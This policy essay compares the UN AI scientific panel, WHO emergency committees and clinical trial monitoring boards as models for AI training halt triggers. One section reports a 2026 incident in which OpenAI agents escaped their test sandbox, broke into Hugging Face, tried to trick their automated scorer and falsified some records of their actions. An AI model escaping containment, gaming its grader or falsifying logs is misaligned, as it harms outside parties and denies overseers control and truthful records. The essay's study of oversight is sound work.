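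UN panel members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and throughout their term. The resolution does not require anyone to publish these declarations, and Tucker and colleagues found none in the preliminary report. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish its members' interests in full and to set up a committee that can exclude a member from a discussion.

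For a halt ruling, excluding the four company employees would be easy, since 36 members would remain. Looser ties would be harder to handle, because companies fund so much AI research that excluding every academic who has taken their grants might remove many of the people who understand frontier models best. A sensible rule would probably bar employees and shareholders of any developer the ruling affects, and require the panel to publish everyone else's ties.

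The panel's money comes from donors. The resolution told the secretary-general to support the panel "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary contributions. When a South African journalist asked Guterres how a UN that was running out of cash could pay for it, he replied that he had no doubt about finding the funds, according to a United Nations transcript. The preliminary report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth, but does not state how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues found it awkward that a body which warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and firms depends on such donors, though they stressed that the missing details are not evidence of capture. Dignum, one of Tucker's co-authors, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating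 the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has itself received Omidyar money.

On 25 September, four days after the panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident, the British news site Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties should be disclosed, but they do not show that a donor changed a finding. As the timing illustrates, a halt panel should expect anyone who dislikes a ruling to look for its members' connections within days.

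Tucker and colleagues also worry about the secretariat because a UN office with its own policy agenda coordinates it. The panel has partly dealt with this by making drafting staff answerable to it on content and to the United Nations University on administrative matters. This protects the wording, but the panel still relies on the UN office for fundraising and logistics.

### Speed, inclusion and rigour

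In August 2024, a year before the UN created its panel, Pouget and colleagues argued in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that no single process could be fast, inclusive and scientifically rigorous at once. Governments accept findings more readily when they helped produce them, but their participation slows the work and can water down the results. A report that covers only the dangers of the most advanced models will frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the benefits, while one that covers everything gives countries more to disagree about. Rigour normally means relying on peer-reviewed research, which excludes the newest evidence because much of it belongs to the AI companies.

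They proposed dividing the work. The UN would produce a broad report over several years with heavy government involvement, as the IPCC does, and independent scientists elsewhere would write a narrow annual report on advanced AI. They warned that a purely scientist-led process inside the UN might dilute the content on risk and still not win the political support that government involvement brings.

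The UN did more or less what Pouget and colleagues had advised against. Its broad, scientist-led panel reports every year without government approval. One preliminary report and one brief are limited evidence, but they suggest that the argument is half right. Forty people from every region agreed on a text in under four months, so a diverse membership does not in itself make a panel slow. Skipping the review rounds and government approval that slow the IPCC made the panel faster, but it also meant less outside scrutiny, as Pouget and colleagues would have predicted, and the loss of the shared ownership that the IPCC's defenders value.

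The Safety Report reflects a different trade-off, keeping outside review but narrowing its subject. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the second edition dropped them to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly to complement the UN panel. Its weakness is that it involves only about 30 countries, compared with the UN's 193. In practice the two bodies now split the topics much as Pouget and colleagues proposed, but nobody is doing the slow political work that they wanted the UN to do. Neither body has secured the support of the US government, which matters more for a halt than for a report.

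The two bodies also share people and evidence. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, worked on the Safety Report as senior advisers, and the UN panel's report cites the Safety Report as evidence. Pouget and colleagues had recommended that the bodies share some experts to help them coordinate, but warned against too much entanglement. If both bodies concluded that AI had doubled the pace of research, their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two groups with different leaders and sources.

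A ruling on a halt trigger would avoid part of this trade-off. It would address a single question, so there would be no dispute over which topics to cover, and governments could approve the trigger in advance. The panel would still have to balance speed against rigour, because the newest company data would be unpublished and unreviewed.

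## What did the UN panel do when it assessed a live AI incident?

The UN panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, is the closest a scientific AI panel has come to judging a current event. It examined that summer's breach of Hugging Face by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet, and it had disabled some safeguards to see what the models could really do. The agents got out, broke into Hugging Face and, according to Axios, broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs. They were trying to score higher on the test, and no human directed the individual steps.

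### From the breach to the brief

OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the public learned of the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company noticed models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the main part of the attack to 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Four days later, the two companies attributed the break-in to OpenAI's own models.

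| Date (2026) | Event | Days after first disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI notices models escaping their test environment | – |
| 8–13 July | Agents carry out the attack, which peaks from 11 July | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 0 |
| 21 July | The two companies attribute it to OpenAI's models | 5 |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees terms for an outside review | 13 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside reviewers publish separate reports | 41 |
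| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief | 67 |

The panel took 67 days from the first disclosure, within Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, but nearly four months from late May. For about seven weeks of that time, OpenAI knew of the warning signs and the public did not. A faster panel would not have helped during those weeks, because it could not have ruled on something the developer had not reported.

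The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly, so its timing may not have depended on the evidence alone.

### What the outside reviewers could see

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relied on published material. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page that presents its brief, lists disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR and wider research as sources, but no internal OpenAI records. The panel therefore depended on METR for an outsider's view of what had happened inside OpenAI.

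Three people carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and published four weeks after agreeing the terms. The terms limited them to seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI also set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The reviewers could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

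OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts that it had selected. When they pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and raised the total to about 1,300, including the reasoning that the models had written as they worked. The reviewers also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not run the model behind most of the activity. OpenAI had blocked access to that model even for its own staff.

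The three reviewers could not read all this in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was one of the two involved in the breach, though it accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to one reviewer's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The reviewers wrote that they took some time to catch errors the agents had made, and that other errors probably remained.

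The reviewers found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They tried to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, but all the ones the reviewers found were small and easy to spot. Greenblatt added that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer.

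METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR stated that the company had removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR stood by its findings, but acknowledged that it worried a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting reviewers in, and that this worry had affected some of its drafting and editing choices.

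*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". On the web forum LessWrong, readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* thought the team was far too small and its questions too narrow. One argued that the review should not be called independent when OpenAI could edit it and decide whether to invite METR again, and wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. Another replied that OpenAI had at least provided more data when the first batch proved inadequate. The complaint about scope is the stronger one, because the reviewers could get more transcripts by asking but could not choose the questions, and a halt panel would need answers to several questions that OpenAI had ruled out.

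### What the panel found

Researchers had long warned that three conditions could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In the announcement by the UN Scientific Panel on AI, Bengio summed up the main finding by saying that "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory" that summer.

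The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. Its "more insidious and grave concern" was that current training methods can give agents goals of their own, and that such agents may break safety rules on purpose and hide what they do.

The immediate lesson is well supported, since OpenAI itself said that earlier signals could have prevented the breach. This incident gives less support to the more serious concern. METR was not free to study how training produced the behaviour, so on that point the panel had only OpenAI's account and research on other systems. The phrase "conceal their actions" may also lead readers to think the agents were hiding from people, which Greenblatt says they seldom tried to do.

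The panel did not predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one, but it also did not treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. It wrote that stopping these agents was no assurance that people could control more capable ones. The panel described how fields such as aviation and nuclear power manage danger, presenting these approaches as options for governments to consider rather than as recommendations.

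It is unclear how the 40 members agreed on the text. The announcement mentions no vote, dissent or outside review. The panel has promised to post updated versions and keep the earlier ones available. That is a sensible way to publish an assessment quickly, but it would not suit a halt ruling. If a developer stopped training because of an unedited draft, a later correction could not restore the lost weeks.

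### Whether any of it was a determination

Bengio's statement that all three conditions "came together" is the closest thing to a determination. He presented this as fact, without a probability, and the conditions were familiar before the incident. But nobody had agreed beforehand how capable an agent must be, or how far its goal must stray, for a condition to count as met. Without such thresholds, he could hardly have concluded otherwise, because agents that have broken into a company against their developer's wishes evidently had an unwanted goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them.

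Under the brief's definition, people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they have no reliable way to direct, limit or stop it. One could argue that this described OpenAI for several days in July, or that it didn't, because people eventually stopped the agents. The panel presented the incident as a warning of one route to loss of control, without deciding whether people had lost control in this case.

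A smaller organisation, the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), did give a verdict. On 6 August it placed the breach and other recent incidents at Level 2 on its own loss-of-control scale, which runs from 0 to 5. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (IST, 2026) defines a Level 2 incident as one that has moved from a test environment into real systems, with several warning signs pointing the same way. Because IST had published the scale in February, it could apply the scale three weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, more than six weeks before the UN panel published anything.

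IST gave its grade quickly, before METR had reported and while IST itself was still asking who else had been affected and what instructions the agents had received. It also had to decide whether agents that had started inside a test counted as having acted in the real world, and ruled that they did. Criteria written in advance can help a body reach a verdict quickly, but it still has to interpret them, and may have to do so before the best evidence arrives.

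The panel could also have considered an actual halt condition, the "critical" risk level in OpenAI's safety policy. The panel took no position on whether the incident had reached that level when it announced its brief.

### The argument over "misalignment"

The main criticism of the brief came two weeks later from three scholars who had already questioned the panel's independence. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the panel had blamed a model for a company's failings. In their view, the system had worked as built, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules. They also asked why the panel had picked this incident first and treated it as a new kind of danger rather than a familiar failure of secure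 design.

METR's findings partly support them, because many of the agents did have impossible tasks. But the panel had also acknowledged the company's part. It named poor cybersecurity as the immediate lesson and explained in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices". Tucker and colleagues replied that the panel then did not follow its own caution, for instance when it wrote that some agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward to help the group. They regard a model's written reasoning as plausible text that does not reveal what the model intends.

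The critics would rather hold companies liable for the damage, which requires no theory about a model's goals. The panel had considered liability but thought it would be hard to prove causation, define reasonable care and cover losses too large for one firm. For a breach like this one, the critics have a good case. Liability is less help against the kind of harm a halt trigger is meant to prevent, because the developer may not be able to afford the damages and paying them can't undo the harm.

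The dispute matters for the wording of triggers. Tucker and colleagues do not deny that agents broke into Hugging Face, but they object to calling it "misalignment". If a trigger required a "misaligned goal", experts who accepted every fact in METR's report could still disagree about whether it had been met. A trigger based on an outward event, such as agents entering another company's systems without permission, would avoid that argument. The companies' joint disclosure on 21 July, two months before the brief, would have shown that such a trigger had been met. The invented trigger lies somewhere between the two, because the pace of research does not depend on a model's goals, but no single event would show that it had doubled.

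### What was at stake

The panel chose its subject, its question and its publication date. It could leave out whatever the evidence did not settle, and its report would not determine whether training continued. The only pause that followed the breach was OpenAI's own, and the panel played no part in it. A panel ruling on a halt would have none of this freedom. The trigger would set the question, and the members would have to answer it on time even if the best evidence covered only a week in July.

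A panel that rules on halts might also get less evidence. OpenAI let METR in when the worst likely outcome was an embarrassing report, and METR still worried about scaring off other developers. If the same report could have stopped OpenAI's training, the company would have had a strong reason not to invite the reviewers back a second and third time. Without those invitations, they would have had to work from the 285 transcripts OpenAI had picked.

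## How fast do expert committees rule in a health emergency?

Since 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has repeatedly had to rule on outbreaks while they were still spreading. Its Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", normally after consulting a committee of outside experts. The committee must answer a set yes-or-no question, whereas the UN's AI panel chose what to ask about the Hugging Face breach. The time a ruling takes varies widely. In 2026 the Director-General declared an Ebola emergency two days after the affected country announced the outbreak, but an earlier Ebola outbreak had gone on for more than eleven months before he declared one in 2019.

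### Who decides, and on what criteria

The criteria come from the International Health Regulations, binding rules that governments adopted in 2005 after the SARS epidemic. An outbreak qualifies if it is extraordinary, puts other countries at risk through international spread, and may require a coordinated international response.

The process normally starts with the country where the outbreak occurs. Its officials answer four questions listed in *Global Public Health Security*: whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours.

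If the Director-General then thinks that an emergency is under way, he consults that government. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), gives them 48 hours to agree. If they don't, he asks the emergency committee for its view and then rules. The affected government can nominate an expert to the committee and present its case, but it cannot ask to postpone the meeting.

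The Director-General picks the committee's members for each outbreak, mainly from a standing roster of experts. Members receive documents through a shared website and meet by video (WHO, 2023). *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* reports that the first committee, on swine flu in April 2009, met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it. The Director-General declared an emergency the same day.

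### Three divided committees

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus was Director-General in all three of the best-known disputes. He followed the committee's advice on Ebola and COVID-19 but overruled it on mpox.

The Ebola outbreak in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) began in 2018, and the committee advised against a declaration at each of its first three meetings. By the third, on 14 June 2019, the disease had reached Uganda. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) reports that the committee acknowledged the disease's international spread, called the outbreak extraordinary and urged other countries to give more money and support. It still concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria.

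On 17 July, after a case in Goma, a city of two million people, the committee changed its advice and Tedros declared an emergency. Some members also argued that a declaration would get the world "to take notice and redouble our efforts", which is not one of the criteria for declaring an emergency.

The decision on COVID-19 took much less time. China first reported the outbreak on 31 December 2019, and a committee of 15 met by teleconference on 22 January. WHO announced that it did not have enough data from China for a decision. The next day the members were almost evenly split, and the committee concluded that it was too early to declare an emergency. By 30 January the virus was spreading between people outside China. The committee agreed that day that it was an emergency, and Tedros declared one, 30 days after China's first report.

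*WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020) is a member's account of the committee's COVID-19 meetings. Jee writes that a declaration requires a consensus, but acknowledges that the Director-General has the final say. The Regulations do not require a consensus, but if members thought they did, those who wanted to wait could hold up the others without persuading them.

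The 2022 mpox committee could not agree either. Mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, was spreading in countries that had never had an outbreak, but few patients needed hospital care. After its first meeting, the committee advised against declaring an emergency. It met again in July without reaching a consensus, and Tedros declared one anyway. No Director-General had overruled a committee before, according to *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein, 2025).

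In other outbreaks, most of the delay came before any committee met, and a committee that rules quickly is little use if the person who convenes it waits for months. WHO published its official notice of the West African Ebola epidemic on 23 March 2014, but the committee first met on 6 August, 136 days later. It found in one two-day meeting that the epidemic met every criterion. The committee for MERS, a respiratory disease, first met about ten months after the disease was first reported in September 2012.

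### How consistently committees applied the criteria

Mullen and colleagues compared 66 committee statements about nine outbreaks with the three legal criteria. The Zika committee recommended a declaration in February 2016 without mentioning the risk of international spread or the need for a coordinated response. The yellow fever committee that year found that the outbreak put other countries at risk and that countries needed more international support, but advised against a declaration.

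The committees also treated missing evidence differently. The swine flu and Zika committees counted gaps in knowledge about the virus as a reason to call the outbreak extraordinary. The MERS committee never called its outbreak extraordinary, although that virus was also new. As the invented trigger showed, a halt panel would need a rule for inconclusive evidence. WHO's committees had no such rule, so each in effect made its own.

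Hemmat and colleagues extended the comparison to 101 statements, up to November 2023, and found the same inconsistency. They also found that committees had begun to explain themselves better. The average statement grew from about 1,000 words before COVID-19 to about 3,000 since, and the mpox committee was the first to discuss all three criteria explicitly and in substance. Its members still disagreed, so requiring reasons may make a ruling easier to check without helping the committee agree on one.

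Both studies rely on published statements, and Mullen and colleagues accept that the committees may have reasoned more consistently in private. Some of the inconsistency may also come from how researchers read the statements. Mullen's team records that the 2009 committee found swine flu extraordinary, while Hemmat and colleagues find no explicit mention of this in the declaration. But a committee has explained its ruling badly if two teams of specialists can't agree on what it found.

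Other countries may respond to a declaration by restricting travel and trade, which hurts the country that reported the outbreak. The legal definition of an emergency does not include this harm. Tedros had raised the concern publicly, and the Ebola committee of 2018–2019 "extensively debated" the effect of a declaration and its "possible unintended consequences". When its members declined to recommend one, they argued that formal recommendations would not improve the response. They were partly judging whether a declaration would help, although their task under the Regulations was to judge whether the outbreak met the criteria. This suggests that the likely harm influenced the outcome, though the published statements do not prove that it decided it.

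The confusion comes partly from the Regulations. One of the four questions governments answer is whether there is a risk of travel and trade restrictions. That risk counts in favour of notifying WHO, but in the committee's debate it seems to have counted against declaring an emergency.

A halt panel would feel this pressure more strongly. The main economic harm from a WHO declaration comes from countries closing their borders, which WHO does not want. A halt is much more certain to cause economic harm, because its purpose is to stop training. If members are allowed to weigh that harm, they will decide each time whether a halt is worth it, and the agreement reached in advance will have little effect. Telling them to ignore the harm would be sensible, but I doubt they could forget it.

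### A second level of alarm

The COVID-19 committee complained in January 2020 about the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision it had to make. Members who thought an outbreak was serious, but not yet an international emergency, could only advise against a declaration, and the public might take that as reassurance. Tedros called for intermediate levels of alert. Other specialists disliked the idea, including Wenham, Kavanagh and colleagues, who criticised it in *Problematic Traffic Light Approaches to Public Health Emergencies of International Concern*. Each extra level also adds a threshold for experts to argue over.

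Governments amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. They created a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". To reach it, an international emergency must come from a communicable disease and meet four further conditions:

- it has spread widely within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
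- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, involving the whole of government and society.

The words "at high risk" allow the Director-General to act before the damage occurs. But the amendment does little about the original complaint, because the new level is above the old one. A committee as divided as the one of January 2020 would still have no level to recommend between an emergency and no emergency. In its *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, the World Health Assembly also asked WHO to develop a risk assessment approach for these rulings, which might make them more consistent.

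The first emergency declaration under the amended Regulations came on 17 May 2026. The DRC had declared an Ebola outbreak on 15 May, according to EMJ's *79th World Health Assembly*, and Uganda confirmed two cases within the next day. Tedros consulted both governments and declared an emergency before any committee had met. He said that no Director-General had done this before (WHO, 2026).

WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives Tedros's reasons for each of the three criteria. The DRC had only eight confirmed cases, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which pointed to a much larger outbreak, and this species of the virus had no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros therefore treated the uncertainty as a reason to act. The statement first included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the DRC's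 capital, that turned out to be negative. WHO corrected the error the same day, and the ruling did not depend on that case.

The committee met on 19 May and agreed with Tedros that this was an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. It reached the same view in August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). WHO updated its recommendations again in November, after another meeting.

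Even before the amendments, the Regulations allowed a Director-General who had the affected government's agreement to declare an emergency and consult the committee afterwards, so the amendments do not explain this speed. Tedros was willing to use that power, and two governments cooperated. It also helped that the case was clear, since the disease had already crossed a border.

WHO published graded risk ratings alongside the yes-or-no ruling. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) rates the risk as "very high" for the DRC, "high" for Uganda and neighbouring countries, and "low" for the rest of the world. A halt panel could also publish risk ratings with its ruling, so that readers would know whether a "no" meant that AI was far from the threshold or just short of it.

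### What an AI panel could copy

A halt panel would need written criteria, but WHO's experience suggests that a short definition is not enough. The word "extraordinary" in WHO's definition has no agreed meaning, and committees used it as they saw fit. A halt panel should define the trigger's terms in advance, give its reasons on each term in every ruling, and explain any departure from earlier rulings. Mullen and colleagues recommended much the same for WHO. They also wanted legal experts on the committees, which had never included a specialist in global health law.

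A standing roster would let officials check the experts' ties to developers beforehand and call on those who suit the case. But whoever picks the members for a particular ruling can influence the result. At WHO the Director-General picks them, which matters less because he can overrule the committee. If an AI panel's vote were final, a fixed rule for selecting members would be safer.

An AI panel could also rule in a short meeting if someone had already prepared the evidence. WHO's committee needed only five hours in August 2026, but it relied on months of case counts and laboratory tests. METR took four weeks to review a single incident. A panel could judge the pace of AI research in an afternoon only if developers had been sending in comparable records all along.

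The most useful feature to copy may be an official who can act when the experts are split or have not yet met. This official could order a provisional halt and give the panel a few days to confirm or lift it. If the panel met as quickly as the Ebola committee did in May 2026, a developer would lose about two days of training to a false alarm. If the panel instead missed a crossing of the invented trigger for as long as the 2018–2019 Ebola committee held back, developers would make as much progress as they would have in about 22 months at the old pace.

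A single official can also cause delays, as the long waits of 2012–2014 showed, so a few panel members together should be able to call a meeting themselves. Perhaps the official should also be able to order a temporary halt without the panel's support, but not to block a halt the panel has approved, because governments and companies would put heavy pressure on anyone who held that veto.

WHO's rules for ending an emergency are a less encouraging model. Its temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, but the emergency continues until he ends it. Polio has been an international emergency since 2014. The committee has kept it in place partly because the world is close to eradicating the disease and might become complacent. At its fourteenth meeting, the COVID-19 committee also cited the need to "maintain global attention". Such reasoning does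 limited harm when it prolongs a warning, but an agreement on AI halts would have to state what ends a halt. Otherwise, developers would have good reason to fear that a temporary stop would become permanent.

### Where the comparison breaks down

WHO depends on governments to report outbreaks, but it can also learn of them when patients turn up in hospitals or when travellers carry the disease abroad and laboratories there test for it. In May 2026, two people with no apparent link tested positive in Uganda's capital within 24 hours. Even so, the virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected it. A jump in the pace of AI research could stay hidden for longer, because it produces no patients and the developer owns the records that would reveal it.

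A duty to notify within 24 hours would still be worth having, since the public learned of OpenAI's early warning signs only weeks later. But WHO's 24 hours start only once a government has assessed the event, so a developer under the same rule could delay notification by putting off its assessment.

Reporting can also harm those who do it. When Tedros declared the Ebola emergency, he thanked the DRC and Uganda for their "frankness" and told other countries not to close their borders, saying this had "no basis in science". Within days, the United States banned entry to travellers from those two countries and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for their residents for 90 days. The legal researcher Reza Khabook warned in Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) that such restrictions discourage governments from reporting future outbreaks. An AI developer would have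 even less reason to report openly if its report could stop its own training.

A WHO declaration also compels little, because the recommendations that follow it are not binding and governments may take stricter measures if they can justify them. Still, as Khabook notes, during COVID-19 governments cited the declaration in emergency decrees and courts considered it when they reviewed restrictions. But a Director-General can declare an emergency on eight confirmed cases partly because governments remain free to decide how to respond. If his ruling automatically closed every border, he would probably want far more evidence first, and the affected governments would be much slower to agree.

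## How do monitoring committees decide to stop a clinical trial?

A data monitoring committee is a small group of outside experts who see a clinical trial's results while it is still running and recommend whether to continue, change or stop it. Such committees have existed since the early 1960s. They have more direct influence than a WHO emergency committee because their advice can end a large medical trial years early. They are a useful model for AI halt triggers because the members agree on a stopping rule before they see the evidence.

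### Who sits on a committee and what its members see

A committee typically has three to nine members, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist, and meets once or twice a year, according to *Interim Monitoring*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides. The trial's sponsor, the company or public agency responsible for it, usually appoints the members. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, advises sponsors to choose people with no continuing financial ties to them or their direct competitors, apart from payment for serving. It also recommends that sponsors usually avoid people with strong known views on the treatment. A similar rule for AI would exclude many prominent experts, who have argued publicly for or against slowing AI development.

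The members work under a written charter, which they and the sponsor should agree on before anyone analyses interim results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter lists the questions the committee will answer, the recommendations it can make, the data it will receive, the meeting schedule and the quorum. It should also bar the members from redesigning the trial after they have seen results, since they could, even unintentionally, pick a measure that favours one answer.

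In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. The committee can see "unblinded" data, which compare the two groups, but often nobody else running the trial can. An independent statistician prepares the figures, and the members discuss them in closed session. The sponsor does not see them, because it might change the trial if it knew which group was doing better. *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)* describes a trial in which three committee members review the results after 40, 100 and 200 patients, and the trial's leaders learn only whether the committee recommends continuing.

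The committee recommends whether to stop a trial, but the sponsor makes the decision because it is legally responsible for the trial. According to the University of Washington slides, sponsors almost always accept the recommendation. A sponsor that has not seen the data has little basis for rejecting the committee's advice.

### Stopping boundaries

Repeated looks at the data raise the risk of a false alarm. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of finding a difference between two groups when the treatment has no effect. If they apply that standard at each of five equally spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 14.2%. With twenty looks it is 24.8%.

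A stopping boundary corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Statisticians express the strength of the evidence as *z*, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. For a single look at the 5% level, *z* must reach 1.96 in either direction. The widely used O'Brien–Fleming rule sets the highest boundary at the first look, when there are few patients and chance has the most effect. For five looks, the boundary at look *i* is

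4.562 / √*i*,

which gives 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. If the treatment has no effect, the results will cross the first boundary about once in 200,000 trials. The last boundary is only slightly stricter than 1.96, so the trial needs few extra patients to make up for the earlier looks.

Suppose a trial plans to enrol 1,000 patients in each group and look at the results five times. At every look, 15% of patients taking the drug have died, compared with 10% of those taking the placebo. At the second look, with 400 patients in each group, the overall death rate is 12.5%. The standard error is √(2 × 0.125 × 0.875 / 400), or 0.0234, so *z* is 0.05 / 0.0234, or 2.14.

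| Look | Patients per group | Deaths on drug | Deaths on placebo | *z* | Boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 30 | 20 | 1.51 | 4.56 | Continue |
| 2 | 400 | 60 | 40 | 2.14 | 3.23 | Continue |
| 3 | 600 | 90 | 60 | 2.62 | 2.63 | Continue |
| 4 | 800 | 120 | 80 | 3.02 | 2.28 | Stop |

A committee that used a threshold of 1.96 at every look would have stopped the trial at the second. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, it stops at the fourth, after another 60 patients on the drug and 40 on the placebo have died. If the drug really is harmful, waiting to guard against a false alarm has led to about 20 extra deaths. At the third look, one more death on the drug would have been enough to cross the boundary.

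Many trials therefore require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit, which the FDA considers usually appropriate. Other standards are less precisely defined. *An evaluation of a combined psychological and parenting intervention for HIV-positive women* describes a trial of therapy for depressed mothers with HIV in which the board looks for "proof beyond a reasonable doubt" and may require a difference of at least three standard errors.

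### Trials that stopped early

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested three drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Doctors were so confident in the drugs that some thought it unethical to withhold them. In September 1988 the monitoring board compared the two groups without knowing which was taking the drugs. In one group, 3 of 576 patients had died suddenly or suffered cardiac arrest, compared with 19 of 571 in the other. That difference would have crossed the harm boundary in the board's new monitoring plan, but the boundary was not yet in force. The members decided to continue the trial regardless of which group was on placebo.

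By April 1989 the count had reached 48, with 35 in the worse group. This gave a *z* of 3.22, past the harm boundary of 2.97. The members then learned that the worse group was taking the drugs. They ruled out mislabelled pills and faulty randomisation, and stopped the use of two drugs, encainide and flecainide. The third, moricizine, seemed safe and went into a second trial, which ended in 1991 after 15 patients on moricizine had died or suffered cardiac arrest in the first two weeks of treatment, compared with 3 on placebo. According to the University of Washington slides, boards should know which group is which, because members who don't know rely more on their preconceptions.

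The Women's Health Initiative, a US government research programme, tested oestrogen plus progestin in 16,608 women after menopause. Researchers expected the hormones to prevent heart disease but feared that they might cause breast cancer. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the monitoring board prepared. Statisticians wrote imaginary interim results, and each board member indicated whether they would stop the trial, continue it or be unable to decide. Under the resulting plan, the board would consider stopping for harm only if the figures for at least one disease crossed the boundary set for it and an index combining the main diseases and deaths pointed towards overall harm.

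In early April 2002, the breast cancer comparison reached a *z* of 3.19, past its boundary of 2.32, and the index also pointed to harm. The board's next meeting was about eight weeks away, so the statisticians repeated the analysis with two more months of data. The *z* fell to 2.92, still past the boundary. On 31 May the board unanimously recommended stopping, and the head of the government institute sponsoring the trial accepted the recommendation at the meeting.

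A parallel trial of oestrogen alone was harder to judge. In November 2003 the evidence on strokes was close to the harm boundary (2.54 against a boundary of 2.79), but the index was balanced and the board could not agree on a recommendation. The institute asked a separate committee to review the results, then stopped the trial in February 2004. As with Tedros's mpox declaration, the decision-maker could act without agreement among the experts.

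### A public dispute between a board and a sponsor

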